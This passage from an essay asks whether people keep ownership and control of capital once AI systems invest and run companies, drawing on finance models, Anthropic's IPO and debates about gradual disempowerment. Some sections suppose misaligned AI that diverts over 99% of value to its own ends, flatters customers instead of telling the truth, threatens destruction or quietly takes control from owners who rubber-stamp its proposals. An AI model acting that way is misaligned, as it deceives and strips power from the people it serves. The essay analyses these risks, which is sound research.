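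The theorem also assumes preferences that tie a person's dislike of risk to their willingness to postpone spending. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, separates the two and finds that investors with less accurate beliefs survive or even dominate under a broad range of plausible assumptions. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an account of the model, splits the growth of wealth into the return on investments and the fraction that the owner spends, as the two-pool formula does. Optimists hold more of the risky asset and earn more for bearing the risk, but larger swings in their wealth offset some of that gain. Their wealth also grows faster if high expected returns make them save more.

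The effect can be small. Suppose an economy's growth varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year, and an optimist overestimates that growth by 0.2 points. Suppose also that risk aversion is 5 and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people postpone spending when returns rise, is 1.5. QuantEcon's formulas then imply that the wealth of an optimist with a small share of the total grows about 0.29 percentage points a year faster than an accurate investor's, and that about half of this difference comes from saving. The optimist eventually overtakes the accurate investor, but at that pace, going from 1% of all wealth to half would take more than 1,500 years.

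Researchers are still working out when less rational traders survive in markets. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which successful strategies spread through a population. In that model, the survival of less rational traders depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other, and on the frictions each group faces. Blume and Easley complained in 2008 that economists often choose replicator dynamics "simply because it is there".

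An investor who owns little wealth can also have a large effect on prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) describes a share that will pay between nothing and $1 and costs 50 cents when only rational investors trade. A newcomer with almost no money then buys claims that matter mostly if the payout is very low. Everyone else would be desperate for income in those cases, so even a small purchase makes the claims much more expensive. Relative to a safe bond, the share's price falls to about 25 cents, however little the newcomer owns. Kogan, Ross and colleagues later found that a trader's effect on prices depends on how much their share of consumption varies, not on its size. Well before it owned much, an AI pool could therefore influence which companies can raise money cheaply, and people could keep some influence over prices after losing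 most of their share of wealth.

### If everyone can buy the same advice

Trammell and Patel use the Kelly rule to ask which people would own the world after full automation. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, those who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up with almost everything, given enough time. They do not recommend the rule to everybody, since a person may reasonably want more or less risk than it involves. They think investing genius will presumably stop mattering, because everyone with the same budget for advice will get the same AI advice. People would still differ in starting wealth, patience, risk-taking and the ability to commit themselves and their heirs to a plan.

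Investors' research budgets are not equal, though. Research that costs $1 million a year takes 0.1 percentage points off the return of a $1 billion fund, but someone with $100,000 can't afford it. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this in a footnote, and cite Piketty's finding that the largest US university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. But 10,000 people with $100,000 each can form a $1 billion fund and split the cost, which reduces the advantage of being a large investor, at least for investments that such a fund can buy.

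An automated trading firm might get more out of the same AI model than other investors because it has spent years collecting data that nobody else has. In a second footnote, Trammell and Patel say they expect such advantages to fade. Their example is the Knights Templar, who were big investors in their day but would probably have no special skill at using future AI systems. That is plausible in the long run, but a temporary lead can have permanent effects. A pool of capital that starts with 1% of all wealth and earns 10 percentage points a year more than the rest owns 7% after 20 years. With a lead of 30 points it owns 80%, and it keeps that share even if the lead then disappears.

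The owner of a system that beat the market might also prefer not to sell its advice, since the advantage would shrink as more people used it. But ordinary investors may not need the best advice. If prices already reflect everything the best-informed traders know, knowing it brings no further advantage. Blume and Easley also cite a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders do not vanish.

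Trammell and Patel are probably right that skill would matter less among people who can all use good AI investors, though the change could come too late to undo an early lead. People's wealth would still grow at different rates even if they all got the same advice. With the 60% coin, a cautious gambler who knows the exact odds but bets 5% of her wealth instead of 20% grows it by 0.9% a round instead of 2%. And if AI systems own wealth themselves, a gap can still open between their wealth and people's when both earn equal returns but one side spends more.

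### Why AI owners might spend less than people

People have reasons to spend that AI systems lack. They need food and homes, they grow old, and they leave money to heirs who may squander it. Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. An AI owner would have to pay for computers and electricity, but when it uses them to invest, their cost lowers its return and is not spending in the usual sense.

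The loss of wages would make the difference larger. Many people now live on their pay and leave their savings alone. Without pay, everything they consume would have to come from their capital or from somebody else's.

Ordinary spending alone would take a long time to end people's majority share of wealth. If people spent 5% of their wealth a year, AI owners spent nothing and both earned the same return, the human share would take 92 years to fall from 99% to 50%. If people spent 2%, it would take 230 years.

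Very high returns could speed this up, because people who expect to be much richer soon may want to enjoy some of the money now. QuantEcon sets out a saving formula that can be applied to a person with an elasticity of 0.5 and an AI owner with an elasticity of 1, who both discount the future by 2% a year. At a safe return of 5%, the person spends 3.5% of her wealth a year and the AI owner spends 2%. At 30%, the person spends 16% and the AI owner still spends 2%. The gap in spending rates grows from 1.5 percentage points to 14, and the time it takes for people's share of wealth to fall from 99% to 50% drops from about 306 years to 33.

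Fast growth can reverse the advantage of accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley show that the survival index needs an extra term when the economy can grow without limit. Suppose that in the earlier example the person correctly believes the event has a 60% chance, while the AI system believes 50%. With the same two elasticities and equal patience, the AI system still wins if the economy grows by more than about 2% a year.

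AI owners need not be thrifty. An AI system that wanted anything besides wealth, such as to do scientific research, copy itself or give gifts to people, would have to spend money on it at some point. One that expected its owners' rivals or a government to shut it down might spend quickly while it could. But if AI owners differed in how much they spent, the wealth of those that spent least would grow fastest and make up a growing share of the AI pool.

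The same would happen among people. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and put 1% of their holdings into trusts that grow as fast as the AI pool, while the rest grows more slowly. The human share then levels off at just under half instead of falling to zero. Trammell and Patel expect more wealth to flow to family trusts and charitable foundations that commit to spending slowly. US law requires foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but foundations can largely get around the rule, and 5% would be a small part of the returns Trammell and Patel expect. Such trusts could preserve human ownership for a very long time, but only by withholding most of the money from their beneficiaries.

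## Whether owning a slice of the whole economy protects people

People can earn the same return as AI systems without investing as well as they do. An index fund buys a small part of every company in a market, in proportion to what each is worth, and then rarely trades. Its owners never have to judge companies or predict prices, so more skilled traders have few chances to profit at their expense.

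The proof in Sharpe's *Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) starts from the fact that investors together own the whole market. Suppose the market returns 8% in a year and index funds own 60% of it. The funds earn 8% before costs, so the owners of the other 40% must also average 8%. If AI traders own 10% of the market and earn 14%, the remaining active investors, who own 30%, must average 6%. The AI traders' extra profit comes entirely from these other active investors. Active investors also pay more for research and trading, so after costs they do worse on average than the index funds.

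Owning a slice of the whole economy protects people well against a gap in investing skill, but not against a gap in spending, and it does nothing for people who have no money to invest.

### What keeping up with the market costs

Sharpe's arithmetic works for a fixed set of shares, but companies keep issuing new shares and buying back old ones. Even an index fund therefore has to trade, and it may get worse prices than better-informed investors. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) estimates how much this matters.

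One cost comes from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. Informed investors apply only for shares they think are underpriced, so someone who applies for shares in every offering gets few of the underpriced shares and many of the rest. US companies have sold their shares in IPOs for 10 to 20% too little on average. New listings add about 1.2% to the market each year, so missing the discount costs an index investor roughly 0.18 percentage points a year. Index investors also lose money when companies join an index. Shares of companies entering the S&P 500 have risen by an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the day they join, and index funds pay the higher price. Pedersen cites an estimate that such changes cost S&P 500 investors at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year.

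These losses are small. Even if AI traders collected the whole 0.28%, they would need about 250 years to halve index investors' share of the market. Pedersen warns that the cost would grow if most investors became passive. He was a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management, so he had an interest in finding that active managers are worth their fees. But he also calls the low-cost index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance.

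Index investors depend on others to decide what companies are worth. If everyone bought a slice of every new company at the asking price, almost anybody could sell shares in almost anything. AI systems that took over valuing companies could influence which ones got money, even if people owned nearly all the shares.

### Growth that no index fund owns

A fund that earns the market's return can still own a shrinking part of the market. Pedersen considers an investor who bought every listed US share in 1926 and then never traded again. Ten years later she owned only about 60% of the market. Her position was better than that figure suggests, because she had collected her dividends in cash and companies had sold many of the new shares for money. But founders pay almost nothing for their shares, and when their companies succeed, existing investors have no claim on the founders' part of the gain.

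Kulveit's prediction that the human share will fall to roughly zero draws on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge thinks people could start out owning all the capital, keep every legal right to it, and still end up with a tiny fraction of the total.

Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital, much as the Industrial Revolution added factories and railways to an economy whose main asset was farmland. People who own most of the existing capital will not necessarily own much of the new capital. In such periods, most growth happens in new companies, while an index such as the S&P 500 tracks big, established ones. Even professional investors cannot buy a stake in every Silicon Valley start-up, and some start-ups need so little outside money that their founders can keep most of the shares.

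He adds that investors cannot tell what a new venture is worth, so they cannot charge it the full value their money creates. Suppose two AI-run ventures each want to borrow $1 million. One will bring in $1.3 million and the other $3 million, but the lender cannot tell them apart. If she asks both for $1.3 million back, the better venture keeps $1.7 million. If she asks both for $3 million, the weaker one cannot pay. To capture all the gains, a lender would need a monopoly on capital and would have to charge each borrower exactly the most it could pay.

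But the lender could instead own all the shares in both ventures. She would then receive the full $4.3 million, even without knowing in advance which would do better. Her ignorance costs her money only if whoever runs the venture can bargain for part of the profit. Human founders can do this because few people have their skills and they can take their idea to another investor. Millidge's argument holds only if AI founders can do the same.

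Economists have formalized this worry as displacement risk. In a 2012 model by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, each generation brings new inventors, who create firms and own them. Existing shareholders cannot buy a claim on those firms in advance, because the founders have not yet entered the market. The new firms also take customers from the old ones. Suppose all companies together are worth $100 trillion, and a year later $110 trillion, of which $4 trillion is shares that new founders kept for themselves. Total value rose 10%, but existing shareholders gained only 6%. An index fund can buy the new shares later, but only at full price.

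The model also implies that investors will accept lower returns on companies likely to gain from innovation, because those shares act as insurance against displacement. People can get some of this insurance today by buying shares in large technology companies, which own stakes in AI start-ups and sell them chips and computing power.

Trammell and Patel add in a footnote that, if history is any guide, most of the profit from a new technology goes to the owners of whatever the technology makes more useful. The railways did more for people who shipped goods than for railway owners. An index fund holds many of the companies that would gain from AI, though Trammell and Patel think a technology's developers still do better than the average firm.

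### How quickly leakage adds up

Leakage is the part of newly created wealth that goes to anyone other than existing owners of capital. Millidge argues that even a very small leak eventually leaves the original owners with little. If they lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, their share after n rounds is 0.99^n. It falls to half after 69 rounds and to a tenth after 229, and the rounds get shorter as growth speeds up.

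This assumes that all capital turns over in every round, so that 1% of the new wealth is 1% of all wealth. If owners keep what they already have and only new wealth leaks, the decline is slower. If a fraction L of new wealth leaks, newcomers earn the same return as everyone else, and nobody spends anything, then the original owners' share is 2^(−L × d) after total wealth has doubled d times. It falls to half after 1/L doublings.

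| Part of new wealth that leaks | Doublings until original owners hold half | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2,345 | 264 |
| 10% | 10 | 235 | 26 |
| 50% | 2 | 47 | 5 |

By this calculation, a 1% leak would hardly matter within a lifetime, even if the economy grew ten times as fast as it does today. At that growth rate, a 10% leak would matter a great deal.

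Millidge guesses that existing owners now capture less than half of new value, which would put today's economy near the bottom row. He gives no data for this. The present is also a poor guide to the future, because many of today's new owners are workers who save part of their pay. If machines did all the work, that source of new owners would mostly disappear, and leakage would depend on what founders and managers could keep.

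### The landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical example is the European aristocracy, which became a minor force within one or two centuries of the start of the Industrial Revolution, in many countries without violence. Landowners had started out with most of the capital and control of politics. Because industry needed enormous investment, they had seemed well placed to own the factories too.

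British evidence supports the first half of this story better than the second. In Piketty's estimates, farmland was more than half of Britain's capital in 1700 and only a small part of it by 1910, so capital did change form. But the historian W. D. Rubinstein, using records of what people left when they died, found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's very richest men until about 1880, when the country had been industrialising for a century.

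Many aristocrats profited from industry because they owned the coal under their estates and the land that growing towns and railways needed. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. The Grosvenor family, who own much of the Mayfair and Belgravia districts of London, are still among the richest in Britain.

The historian David Cannadine dates the aristocracy's decline from the 1880s. New industrial fortunes contributed, but he attributes much of the decline to other causes. Cheap grain from overseas cut farm rents, more men got the vote, governments taxed inheritances, and the First World War killed many heirs. The economists Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used rare surnames to follow English families from 1858 to 2012, and found that wealth was still correlated between relatives five generations apart. Their data cover rich families in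 general, not just titled ones, but they fit poorly with the idea that new industries quickly wipe out old fortunes.

Aristocrats held most of their wealth in land, and family settlements often stopped an heir from selling the estate to buy something better. Their decline shows the risk of owning only farmland or, today, only a house. It is much weaker evidence of risk for someone who owns part of every listed company and can buy shares in new ones as they appear.

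Millidge himself thinks the aristocrats' descendants are probably better off than they would have been without the Industrial Revolution. They lost relative power, which went to other people.

### Private companies and Anthropic's flotation

An index fund can buy new companies only once their shares are for sale to the public. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. They link the rise to intangible assets. A company whose value lies in secret technology is hard for outsiders to assess, and publishing the details would help its competitors. Large investors can afford to investigate such a company privately, so they will pay more for its shares than the public would.

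This could get worse as wealth becomes more concentrated. Companies accept the cost of a stock market listing because it gives them access to many more investors. Trammell and Patel point out that if a few people owned almost everything, not many companies would bother to list just to reach "everyone else's nickels". But AI might counteract this by making intangible assets easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

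By the 19% figure, about four-fifths of corporate capital is in public companies, and the private share includes old family businesses as well as start-ups. But even a small private share can contain much of the growth. Pedersen notes that nobody can invest passively in private companies, because an outsider cannot demand a part of every deal on the same terms as other investors.

The law also keeps most people from buying shares in private companies, however good their AI adviser is. US rules have long reserved most sales of these shares for "accredited" investors, broadly people with an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million besides their home. Before November 2026, a common complaint was that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

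Anthropic's IPO that month let the public buy shares in one of these companies. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so the two sales together covered about 8% of the company.

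Ordinary investors got a larger share of Anthropic's IPO than usual. Most IPOs set aside 5 to 10% for them, while Anthropic planned for up to 20%, according to Choe's *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026). Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO中约15%的股份据悉售予散户投资者* (2026) puts the final figure at about 15%. That would be roughly $14 billion of shares, or a little under 1% of the company. According to Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), people in Europe, Australia and Japan could also take part, though investors had ordered several times as many shares as were on offer.

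Investors who missed out on shares at the IPO price of $83 had to pay more at first. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97. That 17% gain, which went to those who had received shares at the IPO price, is well within the usual range that Pedersen gives. But the advantage can shrink quickly, and by the next evening the price had fallen to $88.91.

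Index funds buy even later. Choe reports that Anthropic could join the Nasdaq 100 within weeks, and that funds tracking that index would then buy its shares automatically. The S&P 500 requires at least 12 months of trading before a company can join.

Still, index investors had owned part of Anthropic indirectly, through Amazon and Google. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Amazon's stake after the sale as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%. A fund that owned 1% of every listed US company would therefore have owned about 0.28% of Anthropic through those two alone, more than a quarter of the 1% it would have owned if Anthropic had been public from the start.

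Anyone could already invest in frontier AI by buying shares in Google, which builds frontier models. *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026) therefore overstates the change when it describes the sale as bringing frontier AI to individual investors for the first time. But the public could buy Anthropic shares directly only after it had become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Someone who invested at a valuation of $1.5 trillion needs the company to reach $3 trillion to double her money, while its early backers had already multiplied theirs many times over. OpenAI had still not listed by early December.

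The sale shows that leading AI companies may need public investors after all. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, whereas Millidge has in mind start-ups that cost little to build. As long as building AI takes so much money, founders will have to sell large stakes, even if the buyers get little say in how the company is run.

### Whether the new owners are people

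None of this leakage has yet reduced the human share of capital. When a founder keeps $10 billion of shares that an index fund could not buy, the fund's investors own less of the economy and the founder owns more, but people together own as much as before. Anthropic's shares also belong to people, or to companies and funds that people own. Even if founders captured all new wealth, people would still own it, though inequality among them would be extreme.

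Rules that keep ordinary people out of private markets do not favour AI systems. An AI system would probably find it harder than a person to qualify as an investor, because it has no bank account or net worth of its own. AI systems working inside a fast-growing company might have better access, but the company's human founders and backers have the same access and can use AI systems to invest their gains.

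Trammell and Patel expect AI to reduce leakage. Today's founders often start without a fortune, so new companies help break up old concentrations of wealth. If somebody owns an AI entrepreneur, its profits would go to that owner instead. In that case the human share stays at 100%, and the people who already have the most capital get most of the new companies too. Millidge's conclusion follows only if some AI founders keep their profits.

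The number of such founders would then matter more than the total leakage. Suppose 10% of new wealth goes to founders, and AI systems working for themselves receive one-twentieth of that. Only 0.5% of new wealth would leave human ownership, and people would still own half of everything after 200 doublings, or more than 500 years at 30% annual growth. If such systems received half of the founders' gains, people's share would fall to half after 20 doublings, or about 53 years.

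## What an owner still decides after delegating to AI

Someone who lets an AI invest her money usually keeps the right to overrule it, but she can use that right well only if she understands what it proposes.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models delegation by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. The top executives may dominate the board, yet they often approve whatever their own divisions propose.

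In the model, a principal (here the owner) and an agent face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates them. At least one would be a disaster, so nobody wants to choose at random. The owner finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. If the owner is informed, she picks her favourite and gains B. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, since her alternatives are to guess or to do nothing. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of investigating, her expected gain is

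E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose the best investment is worth 100 to the owner. She understands 5% of cases, her AI investor understands 99%, and α, the probability that the AI's preferred investment is also the best one for her, is 0.9. She can expect about 90 with the AI's help and 5 without it, so she would be foolish to refuse it. But she makes only 5% of the decisions herself. In nearly all the other cases, she approves a proposal she cannot judge, which Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping.

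The owner's right to overrule the AI investor adds little to her expected gain. Giving it up permanently would reduce that gain by E·e·(1 − α)·B, or about half a point out of 90. The right matters only when she and the AI are both informed and want different things, which is rare if she is hardly ever informed.

Once an AI investor understands almost everything, making it smarter hardly helps its owner. Raising its understanding from 99% to 100% would add less than one point to her gain. Raising α from 0.9 to 1 would add more than nine points, and lowering it to 0.5 would reduce her gain by nearly 38. As AI improves, owners' gains come to depend almost entirely on α.

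The model assumes that the owner knows α and that it is above zero. If the AI investor's favourite projects usually harmed her, she would do better to reject them all and settle for 5, but she would first have to notice the harm. Aghion and Tirole also treat α as fixed, although they mention that a principal might raise it through recruitment, training or rules about what the agent may do. Choosing and training the AI investor may be the most important decision left to its owner.

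### Why owners stop looking

The owner also chooses how hard to investigate. In the model, becoming informed raises her expected gain by (1 − αe)·B, where e is the share of cases the agent understands. With α at 0.9, that gain is 73 points if a poor agent understands 30% of cases, and 11 if an AI investor understands 99%. Suppose each additional check takes more effort, in proportion to how much she already checks. An owner who investigates one case in twenty with the excellent AI investor would investigate about one in three with the poor agent. She therefore gives up control by sensibly choosing to investigate less when the agent is good.

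A human manager whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to look for good projects. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm can therefore gain by giving its bosses more than they can closely supervise. An AI investor might search just as hard however often its owner overrules it. If so, owners would lose one good reason not to overrule it, though checking its decisions would still take them time.

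Urgency makes rubber-stamping more likely. Suppose an owner needs about a day, on average, to understand a proposal, and the opportunity earns money each day until it expires. For each day she waits, she loses a day of the AI investor's version of the project, worth α per unit of profit. If she finds something better, she gains 1 − α for each remaining day. With α at 0.9, she should approve any opportunity that lasts less than nine days without looking at it. With α at 0.99, the limit rises to 99 days. Trust and speed strengthen each other's effect on rubber-stamping, and both could increase as AI takes over more of the economy.

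Shared ownership weakens supervision too. If an investor has $10,000 in a company worth $1 trillion, and a better decision by its managers would be worth $1 billion, her share of the gain would be $10. That is too little to justify an evening reading the accounts, even if she could understand them.

An owner can also let the agent act without approval and, because stepping in is expensive, do so only when the loss is large. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and compare it to impeaching a president or taking over a badly run company. A Robinhood customer who turns off approval of each trade but keeps the power to close the account has roughly this arrangement. It protects her better against a crash than against an agent that costs her 1% a year.

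### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks owners could happily accept all this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and his colleagues, he grants that people would stop earning wages. But some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. He thinks this arrangement would fail only if the AI systems were badly misaligned. He also thinks competition would not force people to give up ownership, since an owner can let an AI system make money for her without any oversight and still keep the proceeds.

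Davidson expects this wealth to belong to a small fraction of humanity. He considers extreme concentration of power a serious danger, and guesses that it is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though researchers have solved alignment.

Davidson also objects to treating the handover as a misfortune. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better on every count. Insisting that humans decide might one day look like letting a ten-year-old decide. He suggests that handing over decisions could increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is right when α is high, since an owner who decides everything herself gets 5 instead of 90.

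Kulveit replied that money can come in under a person's name while that person has little say in how it is collected or spent. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which traces back to customs collectors in about the 13th century. The king once had much influence over the customs and could spend the revenue. He now controls neither the customs nor the spending, though the office still bears his title.

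In his other reply, Kulveit expects the AI systems inside large institutions to pursue the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally in charge. He thinks that even now the head of a state or a large corporation is often more its servant than its master. If a government's AI systems are aligned with the state as a whole, officials end up rubber-stamping the systems' proposals. If the systems are aligned with the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist.

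Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why systems that really did serve the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, such as protecting its people. That question is reasonable for a constitution with clear aims, but it is harder to answer for a company whose official purpose is profit, or for a pension fund whose managers and members disagree about risk. Calling an AI system aligned therefore settles little without specifying whose goals it is aligned with.

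Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit counts a system as aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's goals tolerably well. He thinks people could still gradually lose power with such systems. Davidson would worry much less about them than he does about AI systems that seek power. He also doubts that a middling degree of alignment would last, because millions of AIs doing research could soon improve it, unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

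One of the original paper's co-authors added that people may give up control knowingly. A rich man could accept a deal in which he enjoys wealth and power for a hundred years, after which his AI system gets full control of his property. If enough people took such deals, those who refused might have to follow to compete. The co-author also expects aligned systems to perform much worse than less aligned ones, so firms might know how to build aligned systems and still use the less aligned ones.

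Davidson constructed a version of this to test his own view. In his scenario, anyone who wants to compete must use superintelligent AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends and return the rest to their owner. Companies stop offering truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and customers prefer to hear that all is well. He found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it. In the model, the scenario corresponds to an α below 0.01, so the owner in the earlier example would earn less than 6, hardly more than if she had decided everything alone.

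### How kings lost their power

Kulveit used the British monarchy to illustrate a quiet loss of control. A commenter objected that the loss was not quiet. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed. James II defied it again and lost his throne to a king who accepted tighter limits. Louis XVI was executed in France. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully, knowing what had happened to those who refused. On this account, the history resembles a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest.

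Both accounts fit part of the record. Parliament prevailed over the Crown in the 17th century through force, or the fear of it, but much of what followed was gradual. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, though the right still exists on paper. In 1760 George III gave the government the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed payment of £800,000 a year. He made this bargain because the income no longer covered the costs he was supposed to meet from it, and he may well have been glad of it.

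The same commenter thought persuasion had played a smaller part. Most talented writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them became sincerely convinced that the people should have more power. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because nobody equally witty was writing on the aristocrats' side. AI might reduce this danger, since even a small budget could pay for pro-human content as engaging as anything on the other side. Another commenter attributed the decline to a change in the king's role. Medieval kings were useful to the great landowners because they settled disputes between them, and they lost that justification when they gathered real power for themselves.

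The violent end of Charles I's reign may be the part of this history that matters most to owners of capital. He had a strong legal claim to many of the powers he tried to use, but his attempts to use them helped cause a civil war, and he was defeated and executed. An owner who has approved every AI proposal for thirty years has never tested whether she could still refuse one. But kings lost power to people who had their own armies, taxes and grievances. An owner's attempt to take back control could fail in the same way only if AI systems had some comparable source of strength.

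### Copying a rival's strategy

Davidson's confidence that people could keep their share of wealth is close to the assumption that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

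The argument, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, rests on symmetry. Suppose an unaligned AI system controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and an AI system as capable as the unaligned one. If every group follows the same strategy as the unaligned system, there is no reason to expect that system or any group to do better than the others. People as a whole should therefore keep about 99% of the influence, even if none of them understands the strategy.

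Christiano offered this as an assumption for use in other arguments, and described many ways it could be false. Most obviously, alignment may be hard, so that people's AI systems either pursue other goals or work less well than unaligned rivals. People are also easier to kill or manipulate than software, and they must spend resources to stay alive. An AI system that cared little about survival could threaten destruction that would harm people far more than itself. None of these advantages depends on investing skill, so better financial advice would not remove them.

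Other failures come from what people want. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades will invest differently from a system that cares only about the distant future. Christiano thought this would give unaligned systems a one-time advantage but would not otherwise change the competition. The researcher Wei Dai objected that a one-time loss could still be enormous. Christiano did worry that people would hand resources to some unaligned AI system that "seemed like a good idea at the time", even after others had worked out how to build aligned ones.

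Wei Dai's deeper objection was that an obedient AI system has to defer to its owner even when the owner is wrong. An unaligned rival doesn't, and it can use strategies too subtle for any person to follow. Christiano answered that he meant broader instructions, such as "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", which would leave the system free to use its full ability. Wei Dai pointed out that some of Christiano's earlier work had described obedience in terms of much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment, and suspected Christiano of using the narrow meaning to argue that AI would be safe and the broad one to argue that it could compete.

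In Aghion and Tirole's model, an AI investor that acts only on proposals its owner understands is limited to little more than the 5% of cases she understands herself. If it acts on everything it understands, it can cover 99% of cases, but she must then trust it to interpret "in control" as she would. Strategy-stealing therefore protects owners only if they give up most decisions and α stays high.

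Some kinds of influence can't be held in proportion to wealth. Davidson notes that a minority can match the majority's investment returns by copying its strategy, but that copying doesn't work in a vote. If a vote decided what to do with the resources of space, people with 1% of the wealth might get nothing they wanted. Similarly, someone with 1% of a company's shares receives 1% of its dividends but seldom has enough votes to change a decision.

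### What shareholders kept when managers took control

Large companies provide about a century of evidence on what happens when owners stop making decisions. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classed 44% of these companies, which held 58% of the group's combined wealth, as controlled by their managers. No shareholder owned even 1% of the telephone company AT&T, and ownership was so scattered that the directors could in practice choose their own successors.

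US shares have nevertheless returned between 6 and 7% a year after inflation over the long run, enough to double an investor's purchasing power about every eleven years. Most of the people who earned those returns never influenced a decision. This is the best historical support for Davidson's view that owners can benefit without control.

Shareholders had some help controlling managers. Courts could punish directors who stole from the company. If a company was badly run, its share price fell, and an outsider could then buy it and dismiss the managers. Companies also paid executives in shares, which directly raises α, the chance that the project the manager prefers is also the best one for the owner. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a large enough bonus makes the agent always recommend the project the owner would have chosen. It also gives the agent more real authority, because the agent looks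 harder for projects and the owner checks less.

Some of these protections would work on AI managers and some might not. A takeover would still replace the system in charge. Shares would not motivate a system indifferent to money, so training, rather than pay, would have to align its decisions with shareholders' interests. A court can fine or imprison a human director, but with an AI director it would have to penalize the people or companies behind the system, who might not understand the decision any better than the shareholders did.

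Managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and they care more about it, because an index investor has a little money in hundreds of companies. Investors can mostly just prevent the worst abuses. Millidge expects this problem to get much worse when AI agents run companies, because they would be faster and better informed, would coordinate easily with each other, and may work in new industries that owners barely understand. He thinks people could lose control of companies, with no practical way to regain it, long before they lose their majority of the shares.

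The historical record does not rule this out, because the managers in it were human. They wanted salaries, feared prison and retired at 65, and shareholders could roughly follow what they were doing.

### Who votes the shares

Voting is the main formal power shareholders still have. They elect directors, vote on mergers, and can usually cast a non-binding vote on executives' pay. Most vote by proxy, which means instructing somebody else to cast the vote. Individuals vote only about 30% of the shares they hold, compared with 77% for institutions (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*).

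Institutional investors have long delegated part of the work of deciding how to vote their shares. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, sell voting recommendations and together have more than 90% of that market. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), a director at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, complained that these firms can influence companies without buying any shares. Many fund managers use the recommendations as their default vote. They can override it, but the director observed that departing from any default takes effort. ISS and Glass Lewis therefore have a good deal of real authority, though they have no formal authority.

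In January 2026 news organisations reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, had replaced the two outside firms that advised it on shareholder votes with its own AI tool, Proxy IQ. Banking Dive confirmed that the tool had replaced the firms' advice, citing a memo to clients that described JPMorgan as the first major investment firm to stop relying on outside advisers for its US votes. Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings a year. It gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026).

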